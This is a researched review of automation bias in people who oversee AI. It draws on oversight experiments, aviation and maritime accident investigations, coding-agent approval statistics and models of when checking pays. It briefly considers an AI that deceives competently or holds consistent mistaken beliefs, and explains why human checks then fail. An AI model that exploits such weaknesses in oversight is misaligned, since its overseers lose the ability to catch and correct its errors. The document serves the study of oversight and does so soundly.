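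Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design their comparisons to establish cause and effect. They also judged whether the AI was wrong from the answers it gave on its own, which sometimes differed from the help raters saw. The results are still worrying because raters with help made mistakes more like the AI's, so they had less to add. Unaided raters and Sonnet were about equally accurate overall, at 62.5% and 65%, but often failed on different tasks. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time. Unaided raters recognised 90% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81% for raters who saw candidate answers and 85% for those who worked through subtasks.

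Only Jain and colleagues clearly did better than deferring to the AI every time. They accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident, and for the remaining sentences they used the majority verdict of several people who saw the evidence. This combination was right 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the AI alone. It worked because the AI's confidence was informative. On the sentences that went to people, the AI was right only 60% of the time, and unaided people did better. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes, and the best combination beat the AI by only 0.4 points.

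Once the fact-checkers had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

### What the older models can still show

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far behind current models, so their error rates on questions about surgery or Lojban are now only of historical interest. The experiments did not depend on those rates being typical, though. Recchia and colleagues selected questions so that the model would be right 75% of the time, and anyone could do the same for a current model by choosing harder questions. The participants' task has changed less, since a layperson still has limited time and still has to decide what it means when a search finds nothing.

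Other results are likely to change with better models. The people who exposed GPT-3.5's mistakes often did so by getting it to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues expect this to fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently. A newer model might also write better questions for checking its answers, which would help people as long as it did not share the blind spot that caused the original mistake. Experiments with AI models overseeing other AI models suggest that oversight gets harder overall as the overseen model improves. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 study of four oversight games found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

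Greater accuracy also makes deferring harder to beat. If the model is right on a share *a* of questions and a person catches a share *c* of its mistakes, the person improves on deferring only if the share of right answers they reject is below

*c* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*.

The people who questioned GPT-3.5 gave the right answer in 37.5% of the cases where it had been wrong. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have matched its accuracy if they had rejected one in eight of its right answers, but they rejected more than one in six. If the model had been right 95% of the time and they had corrected the same share of its mistakes, they would have matched its accuracy only by rejecting no more than about one right answer in 50.

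## Accidents and records from working systems

The experiments don't establish whether people make the same errors in real work, where a mistake can kill people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated several accidents, three of them well documented, in which crews relied on automation while other evidence showed something was wrong.

### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the green light that should have confirmed its nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to find out whether the wheel or the light was at fault. The light was at fault because both its bulbs had burnt out. Eight minutes after the crew first reported the problem, the aircraft flew into the Everglades. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

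According to the NTSB's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the autopilot had not broken down. A light push on the control column could switch off its altitude hold, and one of the pilots probably pushed it by accident, perhaps when the captain turned to speak to the flight engineer. The autopilot then held the aircraft's angle but not its altitude. The pilots later reduced engine power, most likely because they saw they were flying too fast, and the aircraft began to descend.

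The altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed the descent, and the altitude-hold light should have gone out. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, about a minute and a half before the crash, but nobody mentioned it. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer noticed that something was wrong with the altitude.

This was mainly an omission error, because the crew missed the descent while relying on the autopilot to hold their altitude. It isn't a pure example, since the chime did signal the problem. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor their instruments and their preoccupation with the light, and mentioned overreliance on automation only in its wider discussion. But the autopilot let everyone work on the light at once, whereas a first officer flying by hand would have had to keep looking at the instruments.

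An air traffic controller in Miami made the opposite mistake. He saw a correct reading of 900 feet on his radar display but asked the crew how things were "comin' along", without mentioning their altitude. He had reason to doubt the reading because the display sometimes showed wrong altitudes for a moment.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. Uneven thrust turns an aircraft towards the weak engine, and pilots correct for this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot couldn't move the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. The captain left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds while he concentrated on the falling airspeed. By the time he switched it off, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right.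 It fell more than 31,000 feet before he regained control. Two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V* (1986) concludes that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. For most of the time leading up to it, the attitude indicator, which shows how far an aircraft is banking, looked almost normal because the autopilot was still compensating. The heading changed by only about four degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the airspeed, the one clear sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, which pilots don't routinely check. The attitude indicator showed a steep and growing bank for at least the last 20 seconds, but the captain was looking at the airspeed indicator beside it.

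This too was an omission error, but the captain made his more important mistake before the instruments showed much. He left the autopilot on after an engine failed, although the procedure in his training manual was to switch it off and correct with the rudder. He would then have felt how much correction the aircraft needed. People overseeing AI could face a similar problem with a coding agent that works around one fault after another, because its results may look normal until it runs out of workarounds.

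Once the aircraft was falling through cloud, the captain saw that all three attitude indicators agreed, yet the crew concluded that they had failed. The indicators were working, and the NTSB attributes the crew's mistake to disorientation. Within about a minute, the crew had relied too much on the autopilot and then too little on their instruments, which suggests that a general habit of trusting or distrusting machines would not explain the accident.

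### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable from its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading but ignores drift from wind and current. The next evening, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

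The receiver had chirped for one second and then displayed the letters "DR" in small type, in a chart room behind the main console. The autopilot did not detect the change, and the map on the console kept showing the ship on course. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position where the ship ran aground and had shown no sign of a fault during the voyage.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why several apparent checks could not have revealed the error. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took that position from the GPS receiver. When the captain visited the bridge, he compared the chart with the electronic map, which used the same data. An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had failed, both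 estimates came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed almost perfectly. An overseer who compares an AI's answer with its explanation is making a similar check, since both come from the same AI.

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, it would have been about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The chief officer may have sincerely misremembered, like the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that never appeared, but people also have a reason to tell investigators that they checked.

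Around 7 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. He took it to be that buoy, although sun glare kept him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. When his lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the lanes, and then blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

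Nobody noticed that the GPS had lost its signal, which was an omission error. The officers also made a commission error by following a false position. The second officer seems to have shown strong automation bias. He knew the buoy was missing but explained it away because the GPS showed the ship on course. Only one student in the AutoCAMS experiment clearly did anything similar, but a missing buoy is easier to explain away than the readings in that experiment.

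Time pressure can't explain the grounding, because the officers had more than a day to notice a conflict, in calm seas and good visibility. Skitka's students had seconds to notice one while also steering.

### What accident reports leave out

These accidents show that experienced crews can overlook or dismiss evidence that the automation is wrong, even when lives depend on it. They do not show how often this happens, because investigators seldom study the voyages on which a crew relied on automation and arrived safely. If pilots left the autopilot unwatched for a few minutes on nine flights out of ten, about nine accidents in ten would happen on such flights even if the lapses had no effect on safety.

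The same 747 engine had lost power on two other flights in the previous four days, and both crews dealt with it safely. Such cases are rarely available for comparison with accidents. But we could use these two to study automation bias only if we knew whether the crews had also left the autopilot on. Researchers could collect this information by observing ordinary flights, as they have done to study the use of checklists.

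Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. An investigator knows that the missing buoy mattered, but that night it was one small oddity among many observations that seemed to fit. The officers reasonably trusted the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS, which had been reliable for three and a half years, but they should still have used the Loran-C receiver they already had.

Each accident had several causes, so it is hard to say how much automation bias contributed. The Eastern crew were flying on a moonless night, the captain had not told anyone to watch the instruments, and company rules had kept pilots from gaining much experience with the autopilot mode the crew had accidentally entered. The China Airlines upset happened at about 2 a.m. Taiwan time, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime. The NTSB considered fatigue but set it aside because he seemed alert to the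 situation, which is hard to judge afterwards.

The NTSB blamed the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* on poor training and equipment design as well as the officers' overreliance on automation. The depth alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it on its harbour setting. *On Your Watch*, an article about automation on ships' bridges, objects to the NTSB's phrase "single-point catastrophic failure", arguing that no single failure could have caused the outcome. The point is sound but a little unfair to the investigators, who named several causes themselves and used the phrase when recommending backup position receivers.

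The reports also differ in how independently they support the psychologists' theory. In 1997, the NTSB cited Mosier and Skitka to explain why the ship's officers had trusted the map, so its interpretation does not separately confirm the theory. The Eastern report is stronger independent evidence because it described crews' growing reliance on automation more than 20 years before anyone coined the term "automation bias".

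### How often people approve a coding agent's actions

Software records could supply the counts that accident reports lack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also come from excellent oversight. If a share *b* of the requests are bad, and a person catches a share *c* of those and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones, the approval rate is

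(1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*) + *b* × (1 − *c*).

If 3% of requests are bad, a reviewer who catches all of them and refuses nothing else will approve 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random will also approve 97%, but will catch almost none of the bad ones. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, so a reviewer who approves 97% is refusing too much. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad, and Anthropic does not report whether users' refusals were right.

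The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything. It doesn't show that they are better at finding mistakes in plans, because they can reject a sound plan simply because they don't want the feature. Users know what they want better than the agent does, but they may know less than it does about the command it proposes.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people still see.

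Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers could see the danger by reading the command on the screen, without checking a second source. Most of those who approved it probably had not read it properly, which would be weak automation bias.

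However, the testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. Some may have read the command and thought it harmless there. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to be careful, but they also see dangerous commands far less often, which could make them less watchful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly.

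About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. That fits the idea that people grow complacent after many uneventful approvals, although the AutoCAMS students did not err more after a longer run of correct diagnoses. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve without reading may have been more common among those who reached 50 requests, because they get through requests faster.

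### Whether people are right to override AI

A low approval rate would not prove oversight was working either. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a research review for general readers, describes experiments in medicine, baggage screening and face matching where people advised by an accurate AI did worse than the AI would have alone, because they rejected too much of its good advice.

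In one study it cites, experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from scans correctly about 60% of the time, and an AI did so 80% of the time. If there were only two possible diagnoses and the doctors and the AI made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 44% of scans, and the AI would be right in 73% of those disagreements. A doctor who always overruled the AI when they disagreed would reduce the accuracy of the final diagnoses from 80% to 60%. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the doctor would have to be right in more than half of the cases they chose to override, which requires some way of recognising the AI's mistakes.

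In-Mind suggests that people override good advice partly because they underestimate AI and partly because they want to contribute, especially when they are legally responsible for the decision. An employer who treats overrides as proof of diligence could easily make this worse.

Good data from the ordinary work of clinicians and public officials in 2025 and 2026 are missing. A useful record would show how often people overrode the AI and whether the overrides were right. It would also need a sample of accepted recommendations, judged later by someone who had not seen the AI's advice. Without that sample, nobody would know how many mistakes the overseers had let through.

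### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

The duty concerns what the provider makes possible. It does not require overseers to be free of bias or set an acceptable rate of approvals or overrides. A provider could presumably meet part of it by putting a clear warning in the instructions, but awareness alone may not help much. STN Atlas, which made the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot, had warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system.

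The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The date in the 2024 version of the Act may therefore be out of date, and the binding one is in the current consolidated text.

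## When checking pays, and what an explanation changes

Someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be making good use of their time. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigators use the word, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator", when the fault may lie in a badly designed system.

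### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

The aviation safety reference SKYbrary sets out the argument that operators are complacent only if they check less often than would be best, and that the best rate is very hard to define for someone supervising a complicated system. Missing a signal is therefore not enough to show that an operator was complacent.

Suppose a pilot's other duties make it best to check a certain gauge once every ten minutes, and a fault shows there for two minutes before it is too late to act. A pilot who follows this schedule perfectly will miss four faults in five. An investigator who knows only that the pilot missed a fault can't tell this pilot from a careless one.

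In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe a related argument by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators may knowingly depend on an unreliable aid because they need their attention for other tasks.

Alberdi and colleagues also studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. It reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. The extra errors could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the software. The software can contribute to a missed cancer in several ways. A reader who would normally recall a woman because of a borderline feature might wait to see whether the software marks it. Another reader might spend so long working out why the software marked harmless areas that they don't finish searching the image. In the second case, the reader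 isn't relying on the software, so a warning against complacency wouldn't help.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best rate of checking for a simulated flight task. By their standard, people with consistently reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, but they improved over time. Complacency should have made them worse, so their improvement looks more like learning an unfamiliar task. This conclusion depends on whether the model assigns the right penalties to looking and not looking.

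*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes a way to judge whether someone checked enough when researchers can't calculate the ideal rate of checking. They can instead work out which checks a particular decision requires and compare them with a log of what the person did. AutoCAMS made this comparison possible. A student who approved a diagnosis after opening only one of two necessary readings had checked too little, even if the diagnosis was right.

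This standard avoids judging people by the outcome. But a check that is necessary for certainty may not be worth the effort, especially if a mistake would do little harm. The AutoCAMS students had instructions to verify every diagnosis, so the standard was fair to them. It would be less fair to an overseer whose employer has never said which checks an approval requires.

Moray and Inagaki's objection also explains some errors better than others. A wish to save effort could explain why students left readings closed. It less obviously explains why others opened every necessary reading and still missed the contradiction, unless clicking took little effort and paying attention took a lot.

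### How uneventful use reduces checking

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias by what people attend to. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A busy person with a reliable aid opens fewer of the underlying readings, or takes in less of what they open. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the person learns that they can get by with less attention, which makes them even less likely to check next time. If they experience a failure, they start checking more again.

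The AutoCAMS results support the effect of seeing the aid fail better than they support a gradual decline in checking. Most of the students who erred had never seen the aid fail, but a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. A single session may have been too short to show a decline that develops over months of real work.

Finding out about a mistake leads people to check more, but overseers of AI may not find out. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so the student soon learned of the mistake. Someone who approves a market report containing a false figure may never hear about it, and will then remember the report as another success. Their checking could keep declining even if the AI were wrong quite often.

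The attention model also excludes operators who lack the knowledge to verify the aid, which seriously limits its use for AI oversight. A trained student who overlooked the nitrogen flow could have avoided the error by paying more attention, but attention alone would not help a layperson judge an answer about the hearsay rule. The model therefore does not explain the errors that most concern scalable oversight researchers.

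### A rule for when to check

The argument about rational checking can be reduced to a simple rule, which serves here as an illustration and doesn't come from any of the experiments. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong;
- *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, if there is one;
- *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer;
- *c* is the cost of checking, in the same units as the loss.

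Someone who accepts the answer without checking expects to lose *p* × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c*, and still suffers the loss if the answer is wrong and the check misses the error. They expect to lose *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an AI's answer has a 25% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.25), a check would find one error in five (*d* = 0.2), an undetected error adds 100 minutes of work (*L* = 100), and the check takes three minutes (*c* = 3). The check saves five minutes on average and takes three, so it is worth doing.

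Suppose the AI adds an explanation that lowers the overseer's estimate of *p* to 0.10. Checking now seems to save only two minutes, so the overseer stops doing it. If the true chance of error is still 0.25, they lose an average of two minutes per answer by not checking. Their choice is sensible given their false belief. They are complacent by the definition used here, but telling them to be more diligent would not correct the belief.

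Under this rule, if the overseer doesn't know enough to recognise an error, *d* is close to zero and checking isn't worthwhile at any realistic stakes. They would do better to find someone who can judge the answer, or decline to approve it.

The simple version leaves out the right answers that overseers wrongly reject when they look for mistakes, as happened with the people who questioned GPT-3.5. If each wrongful rejection also loses 100 minutes, the check in the example no longer saves time overall once it leads the overseer to reject about 2.7% of the right answers. Staying below that rate is hard for anyone working outside their own field.

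The loss can also look much smaller to the overseer than to their employer. If the overseer bears only 40 of the 100 minutes, a check saves them two minutes but takes three, although it is still worthwhile for the organisation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about people who review an AI's changes to software. If the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review becomes rational "even for someone who intends to be careful".

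Treating *c* as a single value is another simplification. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks find the obvious errors, while deeper ones require increasingly laborious work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. Someone deciding whether each extra minute of checking is worthwhile will therefore tend to stop before finding the subtle errors. A fluent AI's mistakes are presumably often subtle.

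### When a better AI lets just as many errors through

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models people who decide how long to check an AI's work. It predicts that when they know the AI's true error rate, and that rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile, a more accurate AI does not reduce the share of errors that get past them, because they check less as the AI improves.

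The result is easy to derive if each minute of checking finds the same proportion of the errors that remain. Call this rate *α*. After *s* minutes, the proportion of errors still undetected is *e*^(−*αs*). With the loss measured in minutes, a person should continue until one more minute of checking saves exactly one minute of expected loss:

*p* × *α* × *L* × *e*^(−*αs*) = 1.

The share of all answers that are wrong and get through is *p* × *e*^(−*αs*). Rearranging the equation shows that this share equals 1 ÷ (*α* × *L*), which does not depend on *p*.

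Suppose an error again costs 100 minutes, and each minute of checking finds about a tenth of the remaining errors (*α* = 0.1).

| AI's true error rate | Error rate the overseer believes | Minutes of checking | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 9 | 10% |
| 15% | 15% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 0 | 25% |

Reducing the AI's error rate from 25% to 15% saves the overseer five minutes per answer but doesn't make the approved answers more accurate. A better AI produces better results only once the error rate falls below 10%, when the overseer has stopped checking. In the last row, the overseer works as fast as if the AI were wrong 10% of the time, but lets through two and a half times as many errors.

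Making the answers easier to check improves quality. If *α* doubles, an overseer who knows that the error rate is 25% checks for about eight minutes instead of nine, and only 5% of the answers still contain an error afterward.

*Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that the exact cancellation depends on the assumption about how checking works. The paper also tests some of its predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. Its formulas describe how someone would behave if they weighed every minute correctly, so they are best used as a standard for comparison.

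Real overseers may do worse than this standard as an AI improves, because rarer errors are harder to spot. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. In the simple rule, *d* would then fall along with *p*. If *p* fell from 0.25 to 0.05 and *d* from 0.2 to 0.1, the minimum loss that would justify a three-minute check would rise from 60 minutes to 600. The paper also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

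Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer total errors. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The extra applications also leave reviewers less time for each one, so checking means giving up more of their other work.

People learn how often an AI is wrong partly by checking it, a benefit that a rule about single answers can't capture. An overseer who stops checking completely won't notice if the AI gets worse, or if their estimate was too optimistic from the start. *Counting the Bandages* puts this as "Autonomy is earned by checking." An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when it isn't worth the effort for that answer alone.

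### What a convincing explanation is worth

In the earlier example, an explanation lowered the overseer's estimate of the chance of error from 25% to 10%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what would justify that drop.

Before reading the explanation, the overseer thinks the answer is 75% likely to be right, which is odds of 3 to 1. They then find the explanation convincing. To update the odds, they should multiply them by

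P(convincing | right) ÷ P(convincing | wrong),

which is how much more often the AI produces a convincing explanation for a right answer than for a wrong one. If the overseer thinks the ratio is three, the odds become 9 to 1, and the answer is now 90% likely to be right. The ratio would be three if, for instance, the AI convinced them on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

But if the AI can produce equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, the ratio is one, and the overseer should still think the answer is 75% likely to be right, however good the explanation sounds. The participants who rated Theta's right and wrong explanations as equally well justified were close to this situation.

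A ratio of three also means that some explanations must fail to convince. With the 90% and 30% figures, a quarter of all explanations would be unconvincing, and their answers would be only 30% likely to be right. An overseer's confidence would rise after some explanations and fall after others, but still average 75%. An overseer who finds nearly every explanation convincing can't justifiably become 90% confident each time, because only 75% of the answers are right. If they can't remember an explanation that made them more doubtful, they are probably giving too much weight to the convincing ones.

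An explanation can still lead an overseer to good evidence. If an AI quotes a clause from a contract and the overseer finds the clause in the original, they have evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. They still need to ask what the AI left out, since it chose which clause to quote.

An explanation can therefore affect oversight in three quite different ways:

- **It can make checking cheaper.** The explanation directs the overseer to something they can test, which lowers *c* or raises *d*.
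- **It can raise trust.** The overseer comes to believe that *p* is lower, so a check seems less worthwhile.
- **It can stand in for independent evidence.** The overseer reads the explanation, feels that they have checked the answer, and never opens the source.

If an explanation makes checking easier, it should help people reject wrong answers. If it raises their trust in the AI or makes them feel they have already checked, they should accept more wrong answers. Those last two effects are hard to tell apart in experiments that record only whether people agreed with the AI, but they may need different remedies. Accurate information about the AI's error rate could correct misplaced trust, but might do little for an overseer who thinks reading the explanation has already dealt with the risk.

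### Mazes in which every mistake was visible

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington tested the first of these effects in five studies with 731 online workers (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). The workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so workers could not expect to do better just by deferring to the AI.

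The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves, such as left, up and right. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers think it saved little effort in the small mazes because people could solve them without help. In the largest mazes, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate overall. The written route contained the same information but didn't help at any size, presumably because tracing it square by square was about as much work as solving the maze.

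The researchers also tried to make the mistakes in the largest mazes more obvious:

| What people saw with the suggested exit | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| List of moves | No clear difference from the suggestion alone |
| Highlighted route | Lower than with the suggestion alone |
| Highlight that stopped at the wall | Lower than with the suggestion alone |
| Highlight that turned blue after the wall | None |

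Only 15 people saw the blue highlight, and each faced three wrong suggestions. Even if we treat these as 45 independent trials, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 7%. The researchers also recruited these people separately instead of assigning everyone to groups at the same time. A bigger problem is that a program can turn the line blue only if it has detected that the route crosses a wall, and then it could reject the suggestion itself. It is reassuring that people don't accept answers they know to be wrong, but we can learn little from this result about errors that nobody has detected.

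People also checked more when they had more to gain. In a study of 114 workers, over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another study, people chose between 100 credits for working with the suggestion alone and a smaller payment for working with the route too. They would give up about 19 more credits, or roughly two cents, for the highlighted route than for the written one.

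Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. Their results show that people respond to how much effort checking takes and how much they gain from it, which supports Moray and Inagaki's objection. But people can respond to both and still check far too little. To show that these workers checked the right amount, the researchers would have had to compare that amount with a standard like the rule above.

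The mazes are also a very favourable case for explanations. Every mistake was visible, so *d* was close to one. The researchers deliberately avoided anything likely to affect trust, and the AI never argued for its route. That probably explains why the written moves did no harm, whereas written arguments have often led people to accept more wrong answers. The experiments are good evidence that easy, decisive checks reduce over-reliance, but not that an AI's reasons usually provide such checks.

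In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos points out that developers have few ways to explain an AI's answer so that checking it takes much less work than doing the task by hand, and says "maybe we need to build some."

Later work suggests that this is difficult. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with an AI agent that operates a computer. The standard display gave people a detailed list of the agent's steps, with summaries, but they still missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. People can check a long record, but doing so still takes effort, as it did with the written moves in the maze.

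The same research found that users' ideas of a correct result were subjective and could change, a complication that mazes don't have. Someone who asks an agent to find a good hotel may decide only after seeing the result that it should have been near a station, in which case no display could have marked the mistake in advance.

Giving people evidence without the AI's verdict is another way to make checking easier, but it did not clearly help the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study catch the AI's mistakes. An overseer who has been given the relevant passage still has to understand what it implies.

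How much an explanation can help therefore depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, contrasts copying facts out of documents with making judgments. A person can compare an extracted date with the original in seconds, so the AI saves time even if someone checks every answer. Checking a judgment can take nearly as long as making it, so the AI saves little time unless people skip the checks. The paper recommends asking vendors whether a tool's citations can be traced and whether it can detect its own errors, since accuracy alone doesn't determine how much work reviewers will have.

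## Prompts to verify, confidence displays, accountability and training

For many tasks, nobody knows how to make an AI's answer much easier to check. It is simpler to leave the system alone and try to change how people use it, with reminders, notices about their responsibilities or training. Aviation researchers began testing such remedies in the 1990s, and others have since tried similar ones on people who review AI output.

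A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a remedy leads people to reject nine more of every 100 wrong answers. If they also reject one more of every 100 right answers, the whole gain disappears. Few experiments on these remedies report both figures.

### Reminders, orders and a lesson about bias

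Skitka tested several remedies together on 144 students, using the flight task from the experiment with 80 students. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons, and the other helped watch for events while working through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive from the automated aid.

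The crews also received one of three kinds of instruction. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and received a short lesson on automation bias that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. All the students knew the gauges and the map were always right. Over four flights, the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events.

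| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must verify, with a lesson on the bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The word "Verify", the order to verify and the second person each made no significant difference. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

The prompt probably failed because it appeared with every directive, so students could not use it to identify which ones needed checking. It was also easy to ignore. A student who had read "Verify" beside dozens of correct directives had little reason to treat the next one differently.

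The lesson on bias seems to have worked better, but the group that received it was also told to verify. The lesson's own effect has to be measured against the group that was only told to verify, and that difference is about 0.7 errors. Skitka reports it as significant, but based on the averages and spreads in the report, and assuming about 32 crews in each group, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The evidence for a difference from the group with ordinary instructions is much stronger. So the lesson and the instruction to verify together reduced commission errors, but it is less certain that the lesson was responsible.

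Accounts of the experiment also conflict. The full report and the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), both state that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract states that omission errors fell instead. The abstract is probably mistaken or describes an earlier analysis, since the other two accounts agree and the full report gives the averages for each group.

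It is also plausible that training would affect only commission errors, because a directive gives people something to check and may remind them of what they have learned. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds them, so they have to be watching the gauges already to notice it.

Skitka does not report whether the lesson made students ignore correct directives. If the mix of right and wrong directives were the same as in the experiment with 80 students, failing to act on just an extra 1.4% of the correct ones would cancel out the gain of 1.25 fewer commission errors. Students who checked a correct directive would see that it was right, but they could still miss some events by responding too slowly.

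*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) reports a later cockpit study in which neither the training nor the prompts helped professional crews. Pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so the lesson may have told them little new. The evidence that the lesson helps therefore comes from undergraduates who had heard it only minutes earlier.

### Warnings that an AI makes mistakes

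The closest equivalent for AI users is a warning. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each one's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors per job. Two applicants had good ratings but lacked an essential qualification, and a third had a poor rating because the dashboard did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

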